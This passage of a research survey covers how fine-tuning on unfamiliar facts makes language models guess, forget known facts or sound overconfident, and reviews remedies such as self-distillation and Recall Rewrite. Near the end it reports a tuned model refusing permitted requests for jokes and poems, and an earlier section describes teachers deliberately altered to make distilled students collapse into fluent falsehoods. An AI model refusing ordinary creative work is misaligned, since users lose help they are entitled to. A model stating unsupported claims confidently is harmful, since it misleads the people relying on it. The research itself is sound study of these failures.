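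Some readers of Goldberg's post objected that Schulman's account treats the model's knowledge as fixed. If tuning updates all the weights, training on the example might add *Solo* to what the model knows, as pretraining would have done. The objection is reasonable, and only experiments can settle how much the model memorises and how much it generalises.

An earlier version of the argument, from Gao (2021), in *Behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, explains why the guesses sound so sure. An expert who writes an example answer uses information h that the model lacks. The best imitation the model can manage is

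P(x) = Σₕ P(x | h) · P(h)

which amounts to picking a value of h according to its own odds and then writing what an expert would write if that value were true. If the model gives 1951 a 30% chance of being someone's birth year, it will write "born in 1951" about 30% of the time, and it will write it without hedging, because experts who know the year don't hedge.

### Sorting facts by how well a model knows them

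Testing the argument requires knowing which facts are unfamiliar to a particular model. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) introduces a procedure for this called SLiCK. SLiCK puts each question to the base model in ten prompts, each with four randomly chosen worked examples of the same kind. For every prompt, it records 16 random samples and the greedy answer, which the model gives when it always takes the most probable next token. The pattern of right answers among these 170 determines the question's category.

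| Category | Rule | Question (right answer) | Some of the model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Greedy answer always right | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) | Ernest Holmes |
| MaybeKnown | Greedy answer sometimes right | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) | Belmopan, Punta Gorda |
| WeaklyKnown | Greedy answer never right, but some samples are | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (Journalist) | Film director, actor, musician, journalist |
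| Unknown | No answer right | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) | Louisiana, New Mexico, Texas |

The questions came from EntityQuestions, a set generated from Wikidata. For PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google base model, 24% of them were HighlyKnown, 23% MaybeKnown, 17% WeaklyKnown and 36% Unknown.

A fact is labelled "Unknown" if the model failed to recall it in 170 attempts. This does not prove that the model never stored the fact, but the category is still useful because, even after tuning, the models answered at most 3.2% of Unknown test questions correctly.

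### What happens as a model learns unfamiliar answers

Gekhman and colleagues tuned PaLM 2-S on sets of about 6,000 questions, six times the size of LIMA's dataset. They kept the size fixed and varied the share of Unknown facts. They tested the model on different questions about the same 12 kinds of fact. None of the training answers helped with the test, so accuracy measured how well the model could use what it had learned in pretraining.

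The model learned the Unknown answers much more slowly than the known ones. Test accuracy peaked after 5 to 10 epochs (passes through the data), when the model had learned most of the known answers but few of the Unknown ones. Test accuracy then fell as the model learned the rest. With a mix of half known and half Unknown answers, accuracy dropped from 43.0% at the peak to 38.8% after 50 epochs, when the model could reproduce every training answer.

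A set with more Unknown facts also contains fewer known ones, which could itself lower accuracy. To check, Gekhman and colleagues removed the Unknown examples and trained on what was left. This made almost no difference when training stopped at the peak of accuracy on a separate set of questions. After 50 epochs, however, the models trained on the full sets did worse than those trained on the filtered ones, and the gap grew with the share of Unknown facts. Unfamiliar answers were therefore fairly harmless until the model learned them. Stopping at the peak, known as early stopping, avoided most of the loss of accuracy, but the researchers warn that it may work less well when the tuning data covers many tasks, since each may peak at a different time.

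They also fitted a simple equation to the results after every epoch:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 · (known examples learned ÷ all examples) − 8.3 · (Unknown examples learned ÷ all examples)

Learning all the Unknown examples in the half-and-half mix should lower accuracy by 8.3 × 0.5, or about 4.2 points, which matches the observed fall. The equation explains 86% of the variation in accuracy.

Training on a single category shows more clearly which facts the model lost. Each cell below gives the percentage accuracy at the early-stopping point, then after 50 epochs.

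| Facts used for tuning | All test questions | HighlyKnown test questions | MaybeKnown test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 40.5 → 40.0 | 98.7 → 98.4 | 60.1 → 58.8 |
| MaybeKnown | 43.6 → 43.2 | 98.4 → 97.5 | 69.9 → 68.2 |
| WeaklyKnown | 39.2 → 35.4 | 95.0 → 73.5 | 59.2 → 55.8 |
| Unknown | 37.5 → 25.8 | 95.6 → 55.8 | 52.9 → 36.6 |
| Natural mix | 43.5 → 41.8 | 98.0 → 95.5 | 67.6 → 61.7 |

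A model trained for long enough on nothing but Unknown facts got 44% of HighlyKnown questions wrong, although the base model had answered them correctly with every prompt. No developer would tune on such a set, and the natural mix did far less harm. Tuning on MaybeKnown facts worked best. It raised accuracy on other MaybeKnown facts by almost ten points compared with tuning on HighlyKnown facts, perhaps because it gave the model practice with facts it could not reliably recall. These differences are hard to reconcile with a strict version of the superficial alignment hypothesis, because all five sets taught the same answer format.

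The damage also spread to seven kinds of fact that were absent from the tuning data. For example, learning where one place is located made the model worse at naming the founder of something else. The effect was weaker on these facts, with the coefficient for Unknown examples shrinking from −8.3 to −3.0. Gekhman and colleagues interpret the spread as a sign that the model learns to give unsupported answers in general, as Schulman predicted. But they measured accuracy, and lower accuracy on known facts could also mean that the model has forgotten some of them.

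### How unfamiliar examples set the default answer

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, tested the guessing habit directly. When a model cannot connect a training question to its answer, it can still reduce its loss by learning which answers such questions tend to have. The best it can do is a "blind guess", a single distribution of answers P that ignores the question and minimises the total loss over the unfamiliar examples:

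P_unf = argmin_P Σᵢ L(P, sᵢ)

Here sᵢ is the training signal for unfamiliar example i. In instruction tuning, P_unf is how often each answer occurs among the unfamiliar examples. Kang and colleagues proposed that a tuned model defaults to this distribution whenever a question is completely unfamiliar.

Researchers tuned two copies of Llama 2 7B on questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects. In the first training set, the right answers were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In the second, the familiar questions were also evenly spread, but the answers to the unfamiliar ones were half B and half C. Both models favoured the right letter on familiar test questions. As the test questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions approached an even spread over the four letters, while the second's approached half B and half C. The training sets differed only in their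 unfamiliar examples, so those examples must have determined how each model answered unfamiliar questions.

On TriviaQA, a model trained only on true answers gave more wrong answers as the questions became less familiar. When the researchers replaced the answers to unfamiliar training questions with "I don't know", the model increasingly said that instead. When they assigned the same number of "I don't know" labels without regard to familiarity, the model abstained about equally often on familiar and unfamiliar questions.

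In reinforcement learning, the reward also sets how a model responds to unfamiliar questions by default. Kang and colleagues gave +2 for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one, so a random guess among four options earns 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75 on average. When abstaining also scored −3, guessing lost fewer points on average, and the model guessed on unfamiliar questions. The model learned to abstain when abstaining scored 0.

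Reward models can likewise learn to give unfamiliar claims high scores by default if their training data contains many high-scoring answers that they cannot check. Kang and colleagues avoided this by training a reward model on graded answers from its own base model, whose answers on unfamiliar subjects were mostly wrong. Reinforcement learning with this reward model raised the share of true facts in generated biographies from 47% to 64%, compared with 53% for a reward model trained on GPT-3.5's answers.

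This is strong evidence for Schulman's claim about questions the model cannot answer. It doesn't explain the collapse on HighlyKnown facts in Gekhman and colleagues' experiment, because a model should give its default answer only when it cannot recall a better one.

### Facts that are stored but obscure

Tuning on a fact can reduce a model's accuracy even if the model saw that fact in pretraining. Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024), in *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction*, trained a small model on invented facts, some far more frequent than others, until it could complete every one in its original form. They then taught it a new question format using either the most frequent or the least frequent facts. Tuning on the most frequent facts gave about 10% better accuracy on other questions. More pretraining narrowed the gap, which suggests it came from differences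 in how strongly the model had stored the facts.

They looked for the same effect in real models with questions from PopQA. To vary only the popularity of the subjects, they chose tuning questions whose answer was "USA", "soccer" or "actor". One tuning set asked about well-known subjects, such as the country of Chrysler, and the other about obscure ones, such as the occupation of Edwin Wallock. All the test questions had other answers, so a model that had merely learned to call people actors would fail. Accuracy was 44.5% after tuning on well-known subjects and 37.4% after tuning on obscure ones, compared with 20.1% for the untuned model without examples in the prompt.

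Ghosal and colleagues explain the gap with a simplified one-layer model. In a question such as "What is Edwin Wallock's occupation?", the model divides a fixed amount of attention between the subject and the type of question. Each training step shifts attention towards whichever part better predicts the right answer. If the model has stored little about Wallock, the word "occupation" is the better clue, because it at least suggests common jobs. The model then pays less attention to the subject in every question about occupations, since they all contain that word. Training on a well-known subject shifts attention the other way.

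In the simplified model, a stored fact becomes irretrievable once attention to its subject falls to

d ÷ S

where S measures how strongly the model has linked the subject to the answer and d is a constant. If d is 0.3, a fact with S = 3 survives until attention drops to 0.1, while a fact with S = 1 is already lost at 0.3. Obscure facts should therefore suffer first. In the PopQA test, the two tuning sets did give similar accuracy on the most popular fifth of test subjects, and the gap opened up on less popular ones. The Llama model tuned on obscure subjects also paid less attention to the names in the questions.

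On history questions from MMLU, Llama scored 61.4% after tuning on the more familiar half of the training data, 55.6% after tuning on the less familiar half and 58.8% after tuning on the whole set. Tuning on a random half of PopQA worked almost as well as tuning on the popular half, so a fair number of well-known facts seems to offset the obscure ones. These results and those of Gekhman and colleagues both support dropping the least familiar facts. They differ on whether the most familiar facts are best for tuning, but popularity is only a rough guide to what a particular model knows, and a "popular half" probably includes many MaybeKnown facts.

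### Known facts lost during tuning

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, study the loss of known facts in the most detail. They define a hallucination as a wrong answer to a question that the model answered correctly before tuning. This definition is narrower than the usual one because it excludes false answers about things the model never knew, so their "hallucination rate" measures lost recall.

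The researchers tuned Qwen 2.5-1.5B, a small base model, on 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown facts from EntityQuestions, then tested it on HighlyKnown facts held out of training. Accuracy on these peaked at 93% within the first two epochs, as the model learned the answer format. It then fell by about 15 points while the model learned the Unknown facts, and levelled off once the model had learned them. Without the Unknown facts, accuracy did not fall and ended at 95.8%. Two larger models, Qwen 2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, ended 11 to 12 points lower with the Unknown facts than without them.

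Accuracy fell more on facts the model knew less securely. On MaybeKnown facts, it dropped from about 64% to 43% in the small model, which fits Ghosal and colleagues' prediction that weakly stored facts are lost first. Leaving out the Unknown facts protected most MaybeKnown facts but hurt recall of WeaklyKnown ones. Training only on HighlyKnown facts cut accuracy on WeaklyKnown facts from around 16% to 4–5%, while training on the full mix left it at about 14%. Limiting the data to what a model knows best can therefore make the facts it knows least well harder to recall.

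### Guessing, capacity or interference

Kaplan and colleagues consider three possible causes:

- **Learned guessing:** the model picks up a habit of answering without a basis, as Schulman argued. Any unfamiliar fact should then do similar harm.
- **Limited capacity:** new facts use up storage and push out old ones. The harm should grow with the number of new facts and affect old facts of every kind.
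- **Interference:** learning a new fact disturbs stored facts about similar things. The harm should depend on how closely the new names resemble the old ones.

To tell these apart, they made up places and assigned each to a real country. Some had names built from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The questions, answers and training were otherwise the same, and the model learned all the new facts in both cases. Accuracy on held-out real places fell by 39 points with a million name-like places, and by 0 to 4 points with random identifiers, however many there were.

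Two intermediate versions replaced one or two pieces of each name with pieces of random identifiers. The table gives the results for 10,000 new facts. It also shows how similar the base model's internal representations of the new names were to those of real cities before tuning.

| New names | Similarity to real cities | Accuracy lost on real places |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
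| Two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| One piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

The type of answer hardly mattered. With a million new facts about name-like places, scores fell by 38 to 41 points whether the answers were real countries, invented countries or random labels.

Kaplan and colleagues explain this by treating the model's memory as a table that links each name's internal representation, its key k, to an answer. Training on "Bergadena is in Greece" changes the score of "Greece" for Milan by roughly

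η · g · ⟨k_Bergadena, k_Milan⟩

where η is the learning rate, g is the strength of the push towards "Greece", and the last term measures how much the two keys overlap. If enough of these pushes add up, "Greece" overtakes "Italy" as the answer for Milan. A random identifier has a less similar key, so less of the push spills over.

The explanation predicts the order of the four rows correctly, but not the size of the differences. In the theory, the total disturbance grows with the overlap times the square root of the number of new facts. Using the similarities in the table, a million random identifiers should do about six times as much damage as 10,000 name-like places (0.45 × 1,000 against 0.71 × 100), but they did less than half as much. The raw similarity scores may overstate how much the keys of random identifiers overlap with those of cities. Kaplan and colleagues present the theory as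 qualitative, and the data support it only in that form.

These results are hard to explain by limited capacity, at least at this scale, because the model stored a million facts about random identifiers and lost almost nothing. The results are weaker evidence against learned guessing. They do rule out a habit of guessing that every unfamiliar fact strengthens equally and that affects all questions alike. But a model might also learn to guess mainly about things that resemble the unfamiliar examples, which would produce the same ordering. The experiment also covered only one kind of fact and tested the model only on places it already knew, so it doesn't contradict Kang and colleagues' finding that unfamiliar examples can teach a model to guess about things it doesn't know. That finding could hold even if interference is what causes the model to forget things it knew.

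### Tuning without losing known facts

If the new facts are not needed, a developer can prevent the model from learning them by updating only some of its weights. In a transformer, the standard design for language models, attention layers move information between words, while feed-forward layers process each word separately and hold much of the factual knowledge. Kaplan and colleagues trained each type of layer alone on the mix of 8,000 known and 8,000 Unknown facts. They also tried self-distillation, which lets the model learn the new facts. The table shows final accuracy for the small Qwen model.

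| Method | Unknown facts learned | Held-out known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard tuning, all weights | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Feed-forward layers only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| Self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Standard tuning without the Unknown facts | – | 95.8% |

Training only the attention layers taught the model the answer format but almost none of the new facts, so few new facts could interfere with the old ones. In the two larger models, the researchers had to restrict training further, to a single component of the attention layers. The result also seems to conflict with Ghosal and colleagues' explanation that tuning causes harm through attention. However, half of the training facts here were HighlyKnown, which by their account should have kept attention on the subject.

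Self-distillation works in three steps. The model trains for one epoch on known facts only, to learn the format. The developer then freezes a copy of it as the "teacher". Finally, the model trains on the full mix, with an added penalty for moving away from the teacher's predictions:

L = L_task + λ · L_distill

L_task is the usual next-token loss and λ sets the weight of the penalty. L_distill is the average over the tokens of

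τ² · KL(teacher ‖ student)

where KL measures how far the student's probabilities for the next token differ from the teacher's, and is zero when they are the same. The temperature τ makes both sets of probabilities sharper or flatter before the comparison. Kaplan and colleagues used λ = 1 and τ = 0.5.

A model can learn new facts while staying close to a teacher that doesn't know them. For example, when τ = 1, the total loss for a token is lowest when the student's probabilities are halfway between the teacher's and certainty about the new answer. If the teacher gives "Greece" 2% and "Italy" 40% for Bergadena, the student should end up at 51% and 20%. "Greece" is now the top answer, so the model has learned the fact. Standard tuning would keep pushing "Greece" towards 100%, which could have more effect on the model's answers about Milan.

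Another experiment, with 10,000 name-like places, supports this interpretation. Applying the penalty only to the teacher's 76 most likely tokens kept the drop on known facts to about 3 points. When the penalty was applied to 76 random tokens instead, the drop was about 10 points, the same as in standard tuning. Methods that limit changes to the weights rather than the predictions helped much less. On the original mix, the best of them reached 83.4% on held-out facts.

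Real instruction data rarely consists of bare facts, so Kaplan and colleagues also tuned the small Qwen model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a public set of instructions and answers. They measured recall with 229 HighlyKnown questions on facts related to the data. They measured usefulness with AlpacaEval, in which another model compares the tuned model's answers to 200 instructions with reference answers.

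| Model | AlpacaEval preference rate | Known facts recalled at the end | Change from the highest score in any run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 38.8% | 82.0% | – |
| Standard tuning | 50.5% | 79.5% | −7.4 points |
| Self-distillation | 52.3% | 85.2% | −1.7 points |
| Attention layers only | 47.2% | 86.0% | −0.9 points |

Both remedies kept recall above the base model's level and still made the answers more useful. The differences are small, however. Standard tuning ended only about six questions below the base model, and AlpacaEval scores varied by a point or two between runs, so self-distillation's lead over standard tuning on AlpacaEval is little evidence of a real difference. The fall in recall of about 17 questions during standard tuning is more convincing. Recall peaked at 86.9% after three epochs but had dropped to 80.3% by the fourth, which the researchers chose for its AlpacaEval score.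 A developer who decides when to stop training only by how much a judge likes the answers can therefore miss the point at which recall starts to fall. Other remedies change the training data, either by rewriting the example answers to fit facts the model can already recall or by training it to abstain on questions about other facts.

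## Tuning answers from people, from proprietary models and from the model itself

The source of the example answers affects how many unfamiliar facts a model learns to state. People write from their own knowledge and from what they look up. A proprietary model has usually learned more facts than the model that imitates it, and its fluent, assured style is easy to copy. Answers sampled from the base model avoid unfamiliar facts but can still contain the model's own mistakes. In experiments with all three sources, where an answer comes from seems to matter less than whether the base model can recall the claims in it.

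### Imitating ChatGPT

In early 2023, several open chatbots tuned on ChatGPT's answers seemed almost as good as ChatGPT. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested that impression in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models* (2024). They tuned GPT-2 and two LLaMA base models on up to 150 million tokens of imitation data, including about 50,000 conversations that users posted on the website ShareGPT. About 70 crowd workers compared answers to 255 new prompts without knowing which model wrote which. They rated about 70% of the imitation model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

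The same kind of tuning lowered scores on Natural Questions. Scores rose after tuning on a second, much smaller dataset of 6,000 examples that ChatGPT generated to resemble the benchmark.

| Tuning data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 17% | 20% |
| Broad ChatGPT conversations | 10% | 15% |
| ChatGPT answers to similar factual questions | 22% | 27% |

ChatGPT itself scored 31%. The benchmark uses exact match, so formatting probably explains part of both changes. Gudibande and colleagues also blame the mismatch between conversational training data and the benchmark. The table is therefore poor evidence that imitation erased facts, but better evidence that training on many answers from a more knowledgeable model did not pass on its general knowledge. Starting from a larger base model helped much more.

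The style was much easier to pass on. GPT-4 judged 57% of the LLaMA base model's answers to be authoritative in tone, and 99% after training on 20 million tokens of imitation data, about the same as for ChatGPT. When asked how actor-critic methods improve on REINFORCE, an older reinforcement-learning algorithm, ChatGPT and the imitation model both gave an overview, a numbered list and a summary, but the imitation model's explanation was wrong throughout. Crowd workers could easily miss such errors, which helps explain the high ratings.

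### Learning from a larger model's answers

Wee and Baghdadi (2024), in *Exploring the Knowledge Mismatch Hypothesis*, tested whether tuning a smaller model on a more knowledgeable model's answers makes it guess. Their larger model was LLaMA 13B rather than a proprietary system, which let them run the same procedure on both models. Each model answered the TriviaQA training questions, and they paired each question with the correct answer if the model had got it right and with "I don't know" if it hadn't. They then tuned LLaMA 7B on either its own set or the larger model's. Every factual answer in both sets was correct, but the larger model's set included answers that the smaller model had failed to give.

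The table shows the average results on 17,524 new questions after one to five epochs of training.

| Model that produced the examples | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B itself | 7,043 | 704 | 9,777 |
| LLaMA 13B | 7,830 | 1,491 | 8,202 |

When tuned on the larger model's examples instead of its own, LLaMA 7B attempted about 1,570 more questions and got half of them right. Its wrong answers more than doubled, but its right answers rose by the same number, so the two versions tie on the truthfulness score at 36.2. LLaMA 7B's own examples are better only if avoiding a wrong answer matters more than gaining a right one.

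The result fits the hypothesis, but it has another possible explanation. The larger model could answer more questions, so its examples contained fewer instances of "I don't know". The smaller model may have guessed more because it was trained on fewer examples of abstaining, rather than because the extra answers were unfamiliar.

### What distillation passes on

Distillation often trains a smaller student model to match a larger teacher's next-token probabilities, rather than only imitate its text. In *Distillation Traps and Guards*, Zhan, Jing and colleagues (2026) distilled Qwen3-8B into a 1.7-billion-parameter student and raised the student's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, from 29.7% to about 46%. A Gemma student improved from 34.4% to about 39%. But scores on a test of common sense barely moved. MMLU-Pro also tests reasoning, so the gains don't show how many more facts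 the students could recall.

Zhan and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to alter the teachers, rewarding some for answers to which a small model assigned a high probability and others for answers to which it assigned a low one. The Qwen student scored 54.6% with the first kind of teacher and 12.3% with the second. The second teacher itself scored 68.3%, slightly better than before the change, so an accurate teacher can still be a bad source of training signals.

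The students that collapsed wrote fluent falsehoods, even on questions they had previously answered correctly. The paper suggests that reinforcement learning had taught the teachers to guess and that the students learned their overconfidence. This hypothesis concerns teachers that the researchers had deliberately made harmful, so it provides little evidence about ordinary distillation.

*Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes* (2026) measures overconfidence more directly, by comparing the average probability a model gives its chosen answers to algebra problems with how often those answers are right. The teacher gave its answers an average probability of 74.5% but was right 44.7% of the time. The distilled student's figures were 48% and 26.6%, so it was also overconfident, but by about 21 points instead of 30.

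*The Illusion of Certainty* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) examines self-distillation in which the teacher is the same model as the student but has extra help in its prompt, such as a worked solution. The student learns to sound as sure as the teacher without seeing the solution that made the teacher sure. On science questions, this training raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 31.0% to 49.1% and its average stated confidence from 90% to 97%. The model was badly overconfident before training, and the gap between its confidence and its accuracy narrowed from 59 points to 48 because accuracy rose more than confidence.

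Their remedy keeps the teacher's reasoning but replaces its stated confidence with the student's own success rate. For a question x, the student writes K answers without help, and the new target is

confidence(x) = (number of right answers) ÷ K

If three of eight answers are right, the student learns to state a confidence of 0.375 rather than one near 1. This lowered average confidence to 38%, about 12 points below accuracy, without reducing accuracy. The experiment didn't test factual recall, but it shows that a developer can use a better-informed teacher's answers without copying the teacher's confidence.

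### Copied length and borrowed details

Human answers can also lead a model to invent details. Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning*, studied this with both human-written and model-written data. They compared full fine-tuning, which updates all the weights, with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. For a weight matrix W, LoRA uses

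W′ = W + BA

where B is a tall, narrow matrix and A a short, wide one. If W has 4,096 rows and columns and the narrow side of each new matrix is 8, the rank used in these experiments, LoRA trains about 65,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The model can still learn a new way of answering, but it has much less room to absorb the content of the examples.

The researchers compared the tuned models' next-token probabilities with the base model's to see what each method changed. With LoRA, the probabilities differed mainly in the first 5% of each sentence and stayed close to the base model's after that. Full fine-tuning caused larger differences throughout. GPT-4 also rated the answers for factuality, though such ratings do not measure recall directly. A LoRA model tuned on 1,000 general examples scored higher than a model fully tuned on 326,000 examples. On medical questions, it also scored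 higher than a model fully tuned on 52,000 medical examples.

Some of the false details came from copying the length of the examples. The 1,000 LIMA answers are mostly long and detailed, and a Llama 2 model tuned on them wrote long answers even when it knew little. Asked about Einstein's major works after 1915, it started with a real paper and went on to list invented ones, including one on the quantum theory of the silver atom. Ghosh and colleagues had GPT-4 shorten the LIMA answers and tuned a second model on the result. Four experts compared the two models:

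| Experts' judgement | Share of prompts |
|---|---|
| Both right, long answer better | 11.5% |
| Both right, with different information | 16.5% |
| Both completely wrong | 21.5% |
| Only the long answer added false details | 32.5% |
| Only the long answer got the main facts wrong | 18.0% |

Shorter examples probably reduce padding with false details, but the table overstates the benefit because the experts had no category for prompts on which only the model tuned on short answers was wrong. In one of the paper's own examples, that model claimed that the Apollo 13 spacecraft crashed into the water and left the crew paralysed, while the model tuned on long answers correctly blamed an oxygen tank for the mission's failure.

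Other errors seemed to come from the content of the training examples. A model tuned on Dolly, a set of 15,000 human-written examples, gave "Hooptown U.S.A." as the longest word in English. The researchers traced the phrase to a training answer about Spokane, Washington, which hosts the world's largest basketball tournament. Experts examined 1,000 false or unhelpful phrases from fully tuned models and linked 87% of them to training examples about similar concepts. They linked only 13.9% of 500 such phrases from LoRA models.

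Those percentages are shares of the errors, not error rates. Deciding where a phrase came from also takes a lot of judgement, so the large difference between the two methods is more convincing than either figure alone. That difference also fits Kaplan and colleagues' finding that new facts interfere mainly with stored facts about similar things.

### Keeping only what the base model can recall

Instead of limiting which weights can change, a developer can remove unfamiliar claims from the training answers. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, compared four ways of doing this with 3,468 prompts and human-written answers from Open Assistant, a crowdsourced collection:

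- **FLAME** replaces the human answer with one sampled from the base model whenever the prompt calls for factual knowledge.
- **Evidence Rewrite** also starts from the base model's answer, but checks each claim against Wikipedia and keeps only the supported ones.
- **UNITcut** keeps the human answer but removes claims to which the base model gives a low probability.
- **Recall Rewrite** keeps the human answer but removes claims that the base model cannot recall when questioned.

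Recall Rewrite, which is new in the paper, uses GPT-5 mini for every step except the third:

1. Split the answer into separate claims and set aside those that need no stored knowledge, such as opinions. These always stay.
2. Write five questions about each remaining claim that make sense without the original prompt.
3. Have the base model answer each question twice.
4. Judge whether each of the ten answers supports the claim, contradicts it or is unrelated.
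5. Keep the claim if at least two questions produced a supporting answer and no more than two produced a contradicting one.
6. Rewrite the answer without the rejected claims, or replace it with a refusal if too little is left.

One prompt asks what dark matter is, and the human answer includes the claim that it makes up about 85% of the matter in the universe. When asked for the percentage, the Qwen 3 4B base model answered 27% all ten times, which is dark matter's share of the universe's total mass and energy, not of its matter. The model gave no supporting answer to any of the five questions and a contradicting answer to each, so the claim failed both tests.

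The answer's seven other factual claims each had at least eight supporting answers out of ten. Eight supporting answers must come from at least four questions, and the other two answers can contradict the claim on at most two questions, so all seven claims passed. The rewriter deleted only the sentence with the percentage, although the figure was correct. Recall Rewrite doesn't fix the model's mistake about dark matter, but it avoids training the model to state a figure it would not have produced.

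Some decisions are less sensible. Another answer stated that Warsaw became the capital of the Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth in 1596. The base model gave the right year nine times out of ten, but it named the wrong city in response to three questions, so the claim was removed. GPT-5 mini also replaced the answer to a simple logic puzzle about pizza with a refusal, even though every claim in the answer had passed. Overall, about 79% of the factual claims were kept, and 302 of the answers became refusals.

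### Results for the four methods

Becker and colleagues tuned Qwen 3 4B on the original answers and on each altered set. They asked each model for 500 biographies and descriptions of 500 subjects from WildHalu, about half of which have no Wikipedia page. "Supported" is the share of claims that the evidence backed, excluding refusals and claims that the checker could not settle.

| Training answers | WildHalu: supported | WildHalu: refusals | Biographies: supported | Biographies: supported claims | Biographies: refusals |
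|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original human answers | 76.6% | 2 | 36.0% | 5,061 | 4 |
| FLAME | 73.0% | 6 | 34.0% | 5,066 | 6 |
| Evidence Rewrite | 80.1% | 1 | 42.3% | 3,663 | 6 |
| UNITcut | 81.2% | 0 | 45.1% | 5,043 | 3 |
| Recall Rewrite | 84.2% | 55 | 56.2% | 2,561 | 252 |

Purely self-generated answers did not help. The base model's answers contain its own false statements, and FLAME trains the model to repeat them. FLAME also discards facts in the human answer that the model knew but left out of its own. Checking the self-generated answers against Wikipedia made them more useful than the human ones. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports a similar problem in reasoning models, where a model trained on its own stated confidence stays overconfident.

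Recall Rewrite had the highest share of supported claims, but it halved the number of supported claims in the biographies. Part of the higher share comes from declining the hardest prompts. This effect can be measured because the standard model also wrote a biography for each of the 248 people whom the Recall Rewrite model described. In those biographies, the standard model averaged 14.7 true and 15.6 false claims (48.5% true), while Recall Rewrite averaged 10.3 true and 8.0 false (56.3% true). Declining to describe the other people therefore accounts for about 12 of the 20 percentage points gained, and more accurate biographies account for the other 8.

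On WildHalu, most of the gain came from more accurate answers. For subjects that both models described, the share of claims that were true rose from about 79% to 84%. False claims per answer fell from 4.5 to 2.6, and true claims fell from 17.1 to 13.8.

The paper's FActScore results, which rise from 34.1% to 76.4%, exaggerate the improvement on biographies. Min and colleagues' original measure excludes abstentions, but the paper's version gives each one a full score. The 252 abstentions contribute 50 of the 76 points, and the biographies the model did write average about 52%.

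Most of the refusals were justified. For 224 of the 252 refused biographies, less than 40% of what the standard model wrote was true. It wrote a mostly correct biography for only one of the 252. It described Maja Jager, a Danish archer, as a Swedish singer and got one claim right out of 22. The refusals on WildHalu were less precise. In 8 of 55 cases, the standard model's answer was at least 70% true, and for the blood thinner Lovenox, all 21 of its claims were supported.

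### Whether unfamiliar claims cause the difference

Recall Rewrite removes unfamiliar claims, shortens answers and adds refusals. To isolate the effect of removing unfamiliar claims, Becker and colleagues built three training sets with the same prompts, 1,777 ordinary answers and 302 refusals. They varied only the share of factual claims that the base model could recall.

| Known claims in training | WildHalu: supported | WildHalu: refusals | Biographies: supported | Biographies: refusals |
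|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 84.7% | 97 | 51.8% | 214 |
| 50% | 78.7% | 45 | 39.5% | 13 |
| 0% | 79.0% | 22 | 39.1% | 4 |

This is better evidence than the test with the two LLaMA models, because all three models here were trained on the same number of refusals, 302. Only the model whose other training answers contained no unfamiliar claims refused often on biographies, which supports the view that training on unfamiliar claims teaches a model to guess. Refusal examples may have little effect if the rest of the data trains the model to guess.

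However, a half-unknown set did about as much harm as an entirely unknown one. Even the entirely unknown set gave slightly better results than the original human answers, although most of the factual claims in those answers were known. Shorter answers and the added refusals may explain this. The number of claims per answer also differed between the three sets, from 12.6 to 16.5, and the researchers ran this test on only one base model.

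The number of refusals in training also matters. When Becker and colleagues limited Recall Rewrite to 100 refusal examples, its supported share on biographies dropped to 43.9%, with 66 refusals, slightly below UNITcut's 45.1% with only three refusals. On WildHalu, Recall Rewrite remained slightly ahead, at 82.8% to 81.2%. For a developer who wants the model to attempt most questions, UNITcut, the simpler method, may be the better choice.

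The main result held for a second base model, OLMo 3 7B. Recall Rewrite raised its supported share from 77.9% to 82.7% on WildHalu and from 37.3% to 47.3% on biographies, while refusals on biographies rose from 3 to 120. The finished official version of OLMo 3, which also had preference training and a correctness reward, scored 78.5% on WildHalu and 51.8% on biographies.

Removing claims had little effect on the Qwen model's general abilities. Its average on four tests, including coding and mathematics, fell from 69.8% to 68.9%. However, it refused 30 of 541 prompts in an instruction-following test, mostly requests for jokes, poems and other creative writing. This is probably because GPT-5 mini had turned some creative answers in the training data into refusals, including the reply to a request for a joke. Stricter rewriting rules could prevent this.

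Using GPT-5 mini on the whole dataset cost about $44. At the same price per answer, processing the 2.3 million answers used for the reasoning version of Olmo 3 would cost about $29,000, plus the cost of running the base model. Long reasoning answers would cost more because they contain more claims. Becker and colleagues did not then apply preference training to their models, so it is unknown whether the added caution would remain afterwards.

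## How preference training for helpfulness changes factual accuracy

Preference training, which usually follows instruction tuning, makes answers much more popular with readers, but its effect on factual accuracy is smaller and less consistent. In two open model families with published scores for each stage, it raised or lowered recall on short questions by less than four points. In other experiments, the trained models stated more falsehoods or stated them more persuasively. RLHF and DPO both reinforce whatever the judges prefer, so their effect on accuracy depends largely on how often the judges prefer the true answer.

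### The RLHF objective

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the mathematics of both methods. In RLHF, the reward model r gives any answer y to a prompt x a single number. To fit it to people's choices, developers minimise the following loss for each pair:

L_reward = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

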